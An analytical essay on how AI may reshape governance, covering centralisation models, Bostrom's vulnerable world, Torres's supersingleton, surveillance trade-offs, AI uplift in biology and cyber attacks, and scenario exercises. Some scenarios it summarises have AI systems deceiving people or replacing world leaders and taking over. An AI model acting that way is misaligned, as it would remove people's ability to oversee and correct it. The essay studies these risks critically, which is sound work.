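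Two numbers describe the trade-off. The first, λ, is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the share of that value, before any gain from coordination, that a manager could realise alone, and it lies between 0 and 1. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the model's rule for dividing profits, which gives three times as much weight to what a manager can do alone as to what she can do with headquarters. If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, α is 0.2, and coordination has to multiply the value of her effort by more than 1.6. Centralisation may still be better below that threshold, but the formula does not guarantee it.

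All this assumes that headquarters can use the ovens. If the ovens are worthless without local knowledge that only the manager can hold, headquarters gains nothing by owning them all, and the manager has less reason to learn, so local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's argument in the model's terms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI undermines it by turning local knowledge into something headquarters can copy, for example by learning from sales records or from recordings of skilled staff at work. The first formula then applies again.

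They then add a limit on processing. With N managers and a headquarters that can deal with only K of their cafés in time, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are a hundred cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only twenty cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort about sixfold before centralisation is sure to be worthwhile. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all hundred, the required multiple falls to about 1.2. Better processing could therefore make central control worthwhile even where coordination brings only a small gain.

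Some firms centralised in this way well before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to set when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to its head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. I put less weight on that figure because it measures how large firms have become, not who makes the decisions inside them.

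The Toronto economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge outwards from the centre. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply, while local staff follow a manual. With AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a large chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Similarly, a town council could use AI to draft its own by-laws instead of waiting for the ministry's lawyers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but they expect the centre to gain wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another.

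Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of a firm. This seems to me the larger problem. Walmart buys at prices it didn't set, and if it misjudges what people in Tulsa want, they can shop elsewhere. A citizen who gets a bad decision from the tax office can't switch to another one. The model also assumes that everyone has a common interest in a larger surplus, which is roughly true of a café chain but not of a country.

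No country has been run with a planner of this kind, so the closest test is a simulation. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, built artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms and scored them on unmet needs, inequality, corruption and eight other harms. Across ten of these economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a simulated market and 0.27 for an improved one. But he warns that his design favours the planner. Only the planner could use the full table of which inputs each industry needs. In a typical run, about 41% of the sectors had no firm, so the market could hardly have supplied them. He also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. Given these advantages, the result provides very little evidence about planning.

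### Society gets AI too

A government that adopts AI will govern people and firms that have also adopted it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can handle 20 bits of variety and its society presents it with 30. AI then adds 10 bits to what the government can handle and 15 to what society presents. The government is now far more capable, with 30 bits, but it faces 45, so the gap has grown from 10 bits to 15.

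Each extra bit in the gap doubles the number of situations for every response the government has. A gap of 10 bits means about a thousand situations per response (2 to the power 10 is 1,024), and a gap of 15 bits means nearly 33,000. If AI added 15 bits to the government and 10 to society, a 10-bit gap would shrink to 5 bits, or 32 situations per response. The argument shows that a more capable government isn't necessarily a more adequate one, but it can't show whether the gap will grow or shrink.

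The café formula gives the same result. If AI raises the number of cafés that headquarters can follow from 20 to 100, but the total also grows from 100 to 500, N/K is still 5 and the threshold stays at about six. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves mention that machines may multiply the contingencies other machines have to consider, so that added capacity only keeps up with added complexity. They also note that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods, when quick reactions matter most. The arrival of transformative AI would presumably be such a period.

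AI could add to the complexity that governments have to handle. If an AI agent can write a competent planning objection in a minute, a council that used to receive forty objections may receive four thousand. Most would probably repeat a few points, so the council's own AI could sort them, and the variety would hardly have increased. New financial products or new kinds of company would be harder to deal with, because each might need its own rule. AI could also make a society simpler in some respects. If millions of people take advice from the same few models, they may behave more alike. That would make a government's job easier, but it could also lead them all to withdraw their savings at the same time.

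### False reports and disputed goals

Even unlimited processing power is of little use to a government if the reports it receives are false, and people who want something from a government have reasons to send false ones. A hospital funded according to the length of its waiting list has a motive to lengthen the list. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce to get easier targets. Hayek's shipper might keep quiet about the half-empty steamer if the planners would take the space. Hayek wrote that society can use such knowledge only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it.

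AI could catch some of this by checking the hospital's list against prescriptions and appointments, but the hospital can also use AI to make its records consistent. Economists have designed rules, known as Groves mechanisms, under which each participant does best by reporting honestly, because each is charged for the effect of its report on everyone else. These rules work under fairly special conditions, including that people value outcomes in money and don't collude. Fernández Salguero tested honesty in his simulation and found that participants did not gain by lying. He cautions that this shows only that the penalties he chose deterred the kind of exaggeration he chose, and that his rule was not a true Groves mechanism.

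Markets have their own rough remedy for exaggerated demand, because buyers have to pay for what they say they want. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* defends Mises by distinguishing economic calculation from computing an answer. Economic calculation compares what people would have to give up for each use of a resource, which depends on their preferences. Sinclair Davidson, an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne, accepts that AI can ease the limits on human reasoning but denies that it makes central planning viable. Neither argument rules out a planner that predicts preferences well from behaviour. Online shops already do this for shoes, though less well for people with unusual tastes.

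Better prediction also can't settle how much each person's interests should count. Suppose a government knows exactly how much every resident would gain or lose from a bypass. The villagers on the present road want it, and the farmer whose land it would cross does not. No further fact about them settles how much the farmer's loss should count, so somebody has to choose the weights, as Fernández Salguero had to when he combined his eleven harms into one score. In a democracy, people argue about those weights at elections and in parliament, and an AI could inform the argument or even suggest a compromise. If it picked the weights itself, it would have taken over a political decision.

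### One controller, one point of failure

Suppose ten regions each run their own welfare system, and each system has a 5% chance of a serious breakdown in any year. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all ten systems break down in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If one equally reliable national system replaced them, the chance of a breakdown across the whole country would be 5%. Both arrangements would affect an average of half a region a year, but when the national system breaks down, no working region is left to help the others or to copy from. These numbers are invented too, and a national system might well be more reliable because it can afford better engineers.

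Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a general trade-off between efficiency and adaptability. Soviet planners expected to outperform capitalism because they thought it wasteful for several businesses to do the same job. Some of this duplication was wasteful, but it also let customers turn to another supplier when the first one failed.

Having ten regional offices doesn't help if they all run the same model, because they will share its mistakes. A government that wants its offices to be independent has to pay for different systems, or at least for staff who can do the work without them. A single system is also a more valuable target for anyone who wants to seize or corrupt it.

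### Can institutions keep up?

A government might have a good response to every situation and still deliver it too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power each one needs falls roughly tenfold while the available hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore begin to grow at roughly the same rate as AI research effort.

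The step from more research effort to faster progress is open to doubt, because it assumes that the trends continue past the point where AI matches human researchers, and that more thinking produces more technology even when experiments take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that drug development would speed up less than mathematics. But even a fraction of the predicted acceleration would be a problem for institutions with fixed schedules, because elections, court terms and human conversation would not speed up. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

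The European Union's AI Act gives an idea of the normal pace. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 13 March 2024 | The European Parliament approves it |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council, which represents the member states, adopts it |
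| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk duties enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original starting date for most high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | New starting date for most high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2028 | New starting date for high-risk AI in products such as machinery, originally due a year earlier |

The proposal for the EU's AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. The EU has since postponed most high-risk duties to a date a little over six and a half years after the proposal (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). If technology changed ten times faster than usual, that period would contain about 66 years of change at the usual pace, roughly the time between the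 Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing.

The EU can act much faster when enough of its members want to. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it became law eight months later. In this instance, the members wanted more time. Slow legislation also matters less when a law regulates uses of AI, as much of the Act does, because a rule about hiring still applies when an employer buys a newer model. It is a greater danger when the technology creates a use that nobody had thought of.

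### Can AI speed up government as well?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep advanced AI out of government. That would help with drafting and analysis, which take up only part of the time needed to pass a law. Suppose a law needs 40 months, with 10 spent on drafting and analysis and 30 on consultation, bargaining and votes (these figures are also invented). If AI did the drafting and analysis ten times faster, the law would take 31 months, and even doing them instantly would only reduce that to 30. The remaining time would shrink only if people agreed to consult less or to bargain through machines, and some of it exists so that the people affected can notice what is happening and object.

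The evidence from public administration is thin and mostly concerns office work. The UK's Government Digital Service reported in 2025 on a three-month trial in which about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. A separate 2025 evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, although measuring productivity wasn't its main aim. Both trials took place in late 2024, so they provide little evidence about systems that can now work for hours unsupervised. A newer system might clear a backlog of benefit claims in a weekend, but the department handling them would still need someone with the authority to sign the decisions and enough staff to hear the appeals.

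## Why might states become unable to protect their citizens?

A government can survive falling months behind with benefit claims, but failing to keep its citizens alive is a more serious threat to it, because in Hobbes's account people obey the state in return for protection. Several writers fear that new technology will let one person or a small group do damage that once required an army, and that states will be unable to stop them.

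### Torres's argument for a "supersingleton"

*Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) draws the most drastic conclusion from this fear. Torres, a philosopher who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, starts from dual-use technologies, which can do both good and harm. For example, equipment that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine may also help someone develop a weapon. Torres claims that such technologies are giving non-state groups offensive powers they have never had.

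Some scholars have replied that states should become a little "less liberal" and put their citizens under mass surveillance. Torres objects that the spread of offensive power also weakens the state's ability to enforce the law, and a state that can't enforce its laws will struggle to run a nationwide surveillance system. Torres concludes that the only escape that seems plausible at present is a "supersingleton", a singleton controlled by a friendly superintelligence and based on a new social contract.

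Two of these claims are empirical, though both are partly forecasts: that small groups are gaining destructive power, and that states are losing the power to enforce the law. The other claims are inferences. Surveillance is bound to fail only if states weaken faster than their surveillance methods improve. The case for the supersingleton is an argument by elimination, so it fails if another remedy would work well enough.

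Some evidence links weak states to terrorism. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites research which found that the less a state can punish terrorist groups for operating on its territory, the more terrorism that territory produces. Scholars still debate which causes which. The research also compares different states, so it doesn't show whether technology is weakening the strong ones.

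### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In fact a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom considers this lucky, because nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make before doing the physics.

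His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
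- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (now about 1.2 billion) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

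| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply |
| 2b | Very many people gain from an act that does slight harm | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
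| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that well-meaning users miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Torres's argument concerns Type 1. Bostrom considers four general remedies and has little hope for two of them. He thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, and that changing human motives would often have to leave nobody in the apocalyptic residual. The other two are preventive policing good enough to stop almost every attempt and global governance strong enough to bind states. Policing alone does little about Type 2a, where the danger comes from governments. Bostrom notes that firmer control at home may even have made past wars bloodier, because it helped states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

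Bostrom and Torres disagree about how state power is changing. Bostrom sees a fast and robust trend towards states being able to monitor their own citizens, at least in the physical world; encryption makes the trend less clear online. Torres thinks states are losing the power to enforce the law. If Bostrom is right, surveillance remains a possible remedy and the supersingleton is not the only one. They could both be partly right, since police may be able to monitor far more than before and still fail to act in time.

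### How much depends on an unknown rate

The same arithmetic lies behind both arguments. If each of N people has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, P is about 63% rather than 100%, because some years would bring two or three catastrophes and others none. As Bostrom points out, the probability that somebody acts approaches 100% as the number of people able to act grows. How quickly it rises depends on p, as the table shows for a million people.

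| Each person's yearly chance | Average time between catastrophes | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 100 years | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 1 year | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 5 weeks | over 99.9% | practically certain |

The dangers in the table range from roughly that of a severe flood to the end of ordinary life, and nobody knows which row applies. The rate is the product of several unknowns. To use invented figures, if one person in 10,000 would like to cause a catastrophe, a tenth of these try in any year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the rate is one in 100 million, as in the top row. A technology that let one attempt in ten succeed would raise the rate to one in a million, even if nobody became more malicious.

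History doesn't narrow the range much. Eighty years without such a catastrophe would suggest that the yearly risk in that period was below about 4%, because a higher risk would have left less than a one in twenty chance of going that long without one. But the risk could have been anywhere from nearly zero to 4%, and far fewer people had the means to cause one then.

Bostrom's own "one in a million" refers instead to the share of people with the motive to cause mass destruction, who become dangerous only once they have the means. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this "apocalyptic residual", which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He also argues that halving their number would cut the risk of Type 1 devastation by perhaps only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one such person or thousands, so halving the number would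 seldom determine whether devastation occurs.

The assumption that attacks are independent is also doubtful, because others may copy the first attack, as Bostrom expects. Copying doesn't change the chance of a first attack, but it could make further attacks much more likely.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI might raise the rate by helping people who lack training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates and nearly all beginners in biology, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. One randomly chosen group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading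 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members generally got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62.

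The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models on people like these, but weak evidence against a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the factor of 1.4 applied to a whole attack, which nobody has measured, AI's contribution would matter far less than the starting rate. It would raise the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 1.4% in the top row of the table, and from 63% to 75% at one in a million.

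Knowledge also turned out to be a small part of the job. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that leading models far surpass people with doctorates on its biology questions, yet both groups in Boston named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle a flask may teach things that a written answer can't. But 55% of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Lack of practical skill may therefore be less of a barrier than many assume, at least for some steps.

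Real attackers would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided, and then combine the separate steps into one process. But they might also have training, colleagues and several years to work, unlike the volunteers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. No comparable trial with models from 2026 appears to be public.

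### Cyber attacks

Computer attacks need no laboratory, and the evidence that AI is getting better at them is much stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures how long a task, in a human expert's working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year, whereas three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends and succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in the test.

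A later version of Mythos Preview also completed attacks on both of AISI's simulated company networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the model began with a foothold inside. AISI says its results do not show how well such abilities would work against well-defended systems.

Since then, OpenAI has concluded that its GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI is judging its own product, but outside testing is consistent with its conclusion. The evaluation firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in 59% of its runs at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for an earlier OpenAI model.

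How far these abilities spread matters even more for Torres's argument. A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own computers and ban customers who misuse it. It loses that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the best open-weight models now match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another. AISI doesn't claim that open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. But if the gap held, small groups would get each new ability within a year of its appearance in closed models.

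Torres's claim that offensive power is spreading has good support in computing, but this evidence falls far short of showing that attackers could kill a billion people. A cyber attack can cause deaths by shutting down a hospital or a power station, but the measurements cover network break-ins, which are mostly for theft, spying or extortion. These crimes are more relevant to the claim about law enforcement, because police can rarely arrest someone in another country.

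### Does defence keep pace?

Defenders get the new tools too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the same advances can strengthen defences and enable faster, larger attacks. AISI has already used leading models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, as *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes. When a developer gives defenders early access to a closed model, they get a few months' head start because open models lag behind. In that time, a large software company can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to all its customers, but a hospital that depends on twenty-year-old equipment may not manage to fix its systems even in several years.

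Biological defence is slower, since people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to millions of others. But some protection can be in place beforehand. Bostrom suggests better monitoring of outbreaks, better air filtration, background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and replacing privately owned DNA synthesis machines with a service from a few closely supervised suppliers. None of these requires surveillance of every citizen. He thinks they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

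Partial measures can greatly reduce risk when combined, because their effects multiply. If three independent safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in a thousand gets through, and a yearly risk of 63% falls to 0.1%. This holds only if the safeguards are independent, and a clever attacker would look for a method that evades all three. Even so, to eliminate the alternatives, Torres has to show that combinations of safeguards would fail, not just that each would fail on its own.

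In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easy, and warns about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance to prevent it.

### The surveillance dilemma

Bostrom describes what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit all the time. AI examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world economic output.

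Accuracy might be a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose that one person in a million is planning an attack, and the system detects 99% of plotters but wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. Among 8 billion people, it would catch 7,920 plotters and accuse about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter caught. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require a system that wrongly accused only one innocent person in ten thousand. At a 99% detection rate, the system would also miss 80 plotters, which is too many if one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions.

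*Special Operations Forces* suggests a less centralised kind of policing. It compares small military teams, which live among the people they protect and make many of their own decisions, to an immune system that deals with threats while they are still small. Large conventional forces may wreck the society around the threat, as happened after the invasion of Iraq. But the comparison fails for a weapon that needs to succeed only once, because a healthy body survives many infections that its immune system is slow to notice. Armed teams with that much freedom would also need oversight.

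Whoever runs a surveillance system can turn it on critics and rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists better surveillance both as a way to catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup and as a way for a regime to make its values permanent. Bostrom concedes that the surveillance system he describes could help despots survive and make it impossible for people with unpopular beliefs to hide. Waiting for proof of the threat before building it might not work, because the warning could come only days or hours ahead and the system would take years to build. He suggests building it early, keeping most of it switched off, and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it, but a government that controlled all those bodies could still switch it on.

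The case for such surveillance also depends on the unknown yearly chance of catastrophe. Most people would accept the cameras if that chance were 63%, but if it were 1%, even a modest chance of lasting tyranny could be the greater danger. Bostrom gives no estimate that would decide between these cases, and he says explicitly that he is not judging whether such a system would be desirable overall.

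### Relying on a friendly superintelligence

Torres's remedy, the supersingleton, requires a solution to the control problem, which is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people improves human lives. Torres acknowledges that nobody has solved this problem and offers the argument as a new reason to give it priority. But if the problem turns out to be insoluble, or takes fifty years to solve, the supersingleton provides no protection in the meantime.

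A superintelligence might also fail to avoid the surveillance dilemma. However intelligent it was, it could not stop every attack without knowing what people were doing in their kitchens and garages, and much of that information exists nowhere else. Citizens would be watched by a machine instead of the officers Bostrom imagines. A friendly machine would presumably abuse this surveillance less than a government would. But if its designers had made a mistake, nobody could remove it, because it would be a singleton.

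Trying to build a supersingleton carries its own risk. Bostrom cites the race for superintelligence as a real case of competition pushing powerful actors into danger, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. A government persuaded by Torres that only a supersingleton can save it would have one more reason to hurry. Air filters, background checks and software repairs can't guarantee complete security, but they don't create that pressure, and they would still be useful if superintelligence were never built.

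## What do the peaceful scenarios describe, and what can they prove?

Torres's supersingleton, Bostrom's freedom tags and better air filters are all meant to prevent a catastrophe. Peaceful scenarios start with a world that nobody has destroyed, describe life in it, and then give a possible explanation of how people got there.

### A contest with peace in the rules

The Future of Life Institute opened its worldbuilding contest in January 2022, with a first prize of $20,000. Novelists and film studios often work out the history, technology and politics of an invented world before they set a story in it, and contestants had to do the same for our own world in 2045. According to the Future of Life Institute, 144 teams from 44 countries took part, with 352 members between them, and 20 worlds reached the final. Each entry had four parts:

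- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year
- two short stories, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045
- answers to 14 questions, most of them in under 250 words
- a picture, film, piece of music or other work that wasn't text

Contestants had to say how their world had avoided AI arms races and wars, who made national decisions in the United States, the European Union and China, and which new social institution had mattered most. The ground rules excluded major wars and dystopian worlds, and required that AGI had existed for at least five years and that India, Africa and South America were rising.

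These worlds therefore assume peace. The rules required every team to leave out a major war, so their agreement on this is not evidence that peace is likely. The institute explains in a note on its announcement that the rules were assumptions, chosen to make contestants concentrate on how to avoid wars and upsets of power as AGI arrives. Any value an entry has as evidence lies in its explanation of how its world avoids them, and the question about arms races and wars allowed fewer than 250 words for this.

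In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre explains that the organisers wanted AI to be the one great change and so kept today's centres of power. He admits to some tension between a technology that can do most human work and a world that still looks familiar, and he left it to the contestants to resolve. Some readers of the announcement thought this was impossible because they expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI. A recognisable balance of power after five years of AGI therefore looked contradictory to them. One of the organisers replied that such a rapid take-off was not guaranteed. Whether the contest's rules are consistent thus depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

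The finalists disagreed widely about politics. Wagner summarises several of the worlds, including his own, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. In the table, a prediction market lets people bet on future events, liquid democracy lets voters pass their votes to delegates, and sortition means choosing officials by lot.

| World | Result | Political form |
|---|---|---|
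| "To Light" | First prize | A worldwide alliance builds a safe AGI, and everyone gets an equal share of humanity's future resources |
| Meraki | Second prize | A central AI hub directs largely autonomous regional systems |
| Wagner's world | Finalist | Governments make wiser decisions with prediction markets and liquid democracy |
| A Kenyan team's world | Finalist | "Digital nations" supersede today's political divisions |
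| World 262 | Finalist | Government by sortition |

### "To Light"

Mako Yass, a self-described "stray philosopher-designer" living in Auckland, wrote the winning world alone. In it, by 2045, dove-shaped drones are handing out free sachets of Brightmoss, a living medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can choose to move their minds into a stronger and more flexible form, and a few have settled around the sun. Others refuse all of this and live in low-tech communities. Nobody forces the medicine on them, but the rest of humanity keeps trying to persuade them.

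The political part of the story comes earlier. In the interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, Yass says the world first has to learn how dangerous its situation is. Researchers in the story find a way to read an AI system's predictions directly, bypassing the part that communicates with people, so the system has no opportunity to lie. One team might then report that a new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. The shock leads governments to form the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, whose members build a safe AGI together in secure virtual spaces. Because the AGI's goals match people's, it hands control back to them.

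Virtual reality also helps. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours wearing glasses that can put people from rival laboratories in the same virtual room. Yass wonders how anyone could keep an arms race going under those conditions, but American and Soviet physicists met at conferences throughout the Cold War while both countries kept building missiles.

In Yass's scenario, wealth is almost perfectly equal because each person receives the same share of all the resources humanity will ever reach, along with excellent financial advice. Yass doesn't claim to know how the shares would work, or whether they would stay equal without further redistribution.

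He also admits that the world probably couldn't build such an alliance yet, and that reading an AI's real expectations may be very hard if developers keep building on language models, which learn to lie before they learn to care about the truth. Developers have kept building on them. Before the contest he saw no solution to the geopolitical problem and could only hope that companies would behave well. While writing "To Light" he found one potential solution, though it isn't guaranteed to work.

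Yass makes a modest but real contribution to politics by turning a vague hope for cooperation into a series of steps that other people can criticise. The step from fear to alliance looks weakest to me, since a government that learned how dangerous advanced AI was might decide to build it first.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote *Advanced AI* (2025) for policymakers. It starts from different assumptions about AI and lets each path end in two ways, whereas the contest fixed the outcome and asked for a path to it.

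Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations team listed 25 factors that could change the course of AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with the help of 20 experts.

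The team left out as "irrelevant" worlds in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said it did this because misuse is more useful to plan for, not because such worlds are unlikely. The collection therefore contains more trouble than an unbiased sample would, while the contest contains less. The team also declined to say how likely any scenario was, so the number of bad endings is not evidence of how likely a bad outcome is.

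*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, arranges the scenarios on two axes. The first is whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off. The second is whether one actor dominates the development of advanced AI or many compete.

| Scenario | Pace and control | Politics in the first ending | Politics in the second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Slow progress, many developers | *A Bright Winter*: existing institutions have time to adapt | *Decentralised Mayhem*: the EU creates a cyber police force, and governments ban the open release of large models |
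| Big AI | Moderate progress, a few dominant firms | *The Agent Economy*: governments face rising unemployment and public anger | *Silicon Blackmail*: firms in effect veto laws by threatening to withdraw their services |
| Diplomacy | Fast progress, then restrictions after an accident | *Licensed Utopia*: a treaty body licenses, inspects and taxes AI companies | *Unstable Pause*: an agreement between the United States and China wears away |
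| Arms Race | Fast progress in two rival state projects | *Hot War*: largely automated commands fight over Taiwan | *Multipolar World*: three blocs watch one another, and a monitoring body gains power |
| Take-off | Very fast progress, spread by open models | *The Cognitive Revolution*: AI systems run a de facto world government and consult people | *Loss of Control*: AI systems replace the world's leaders, then take over openly |

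Nine of the ten endings avoid a war between great powers, but few are peaceful in the fuller sense. In *Multipolar World*, people live under the constant threat of conflict, and many stop investing in their careers. In *Silicon Blackmail*, elections and civil liberties survive, but three companies effectively decide which laws parliaments can pass. Both endings would satisfy the contest's rule against major wars. The team had first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and added *Multipolar World* because of the reviewers.

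The new institutions are mostly enlarged versions of old ones. In *Licensed Utopia*, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects AI because there is little time to set up another body. The treaty countries divide a 25% tax on licensed companies according to population and need, and can raise the limit on model capability by supermajority. Only the Take-off endings change who governs. No ending replaces territorial states with voluntary communities or chooses rulers by lot. The contest asked every team for a new social institution, but Özcan and colleagues had no such requirement, so the difference may only reflect what each group was asked to write.

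### What 2026 has overtaken

All five storylines begin in the middle of 2025, so it is already possible to check the first stretch of each.

The Plateau has matched events least well. In that scenario, AI agents still lose track of long tasks, investors have lost confidence, and progress has flattened by late 2026. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reported that the group could hardly measure the newest systems. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tests can reliably detect. Planned investment has also risen. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the capital spending planned for 2026 by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $725 billion, 77% more than the year before. Progress could still level off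 later, but at a much higher level than in the scenario.

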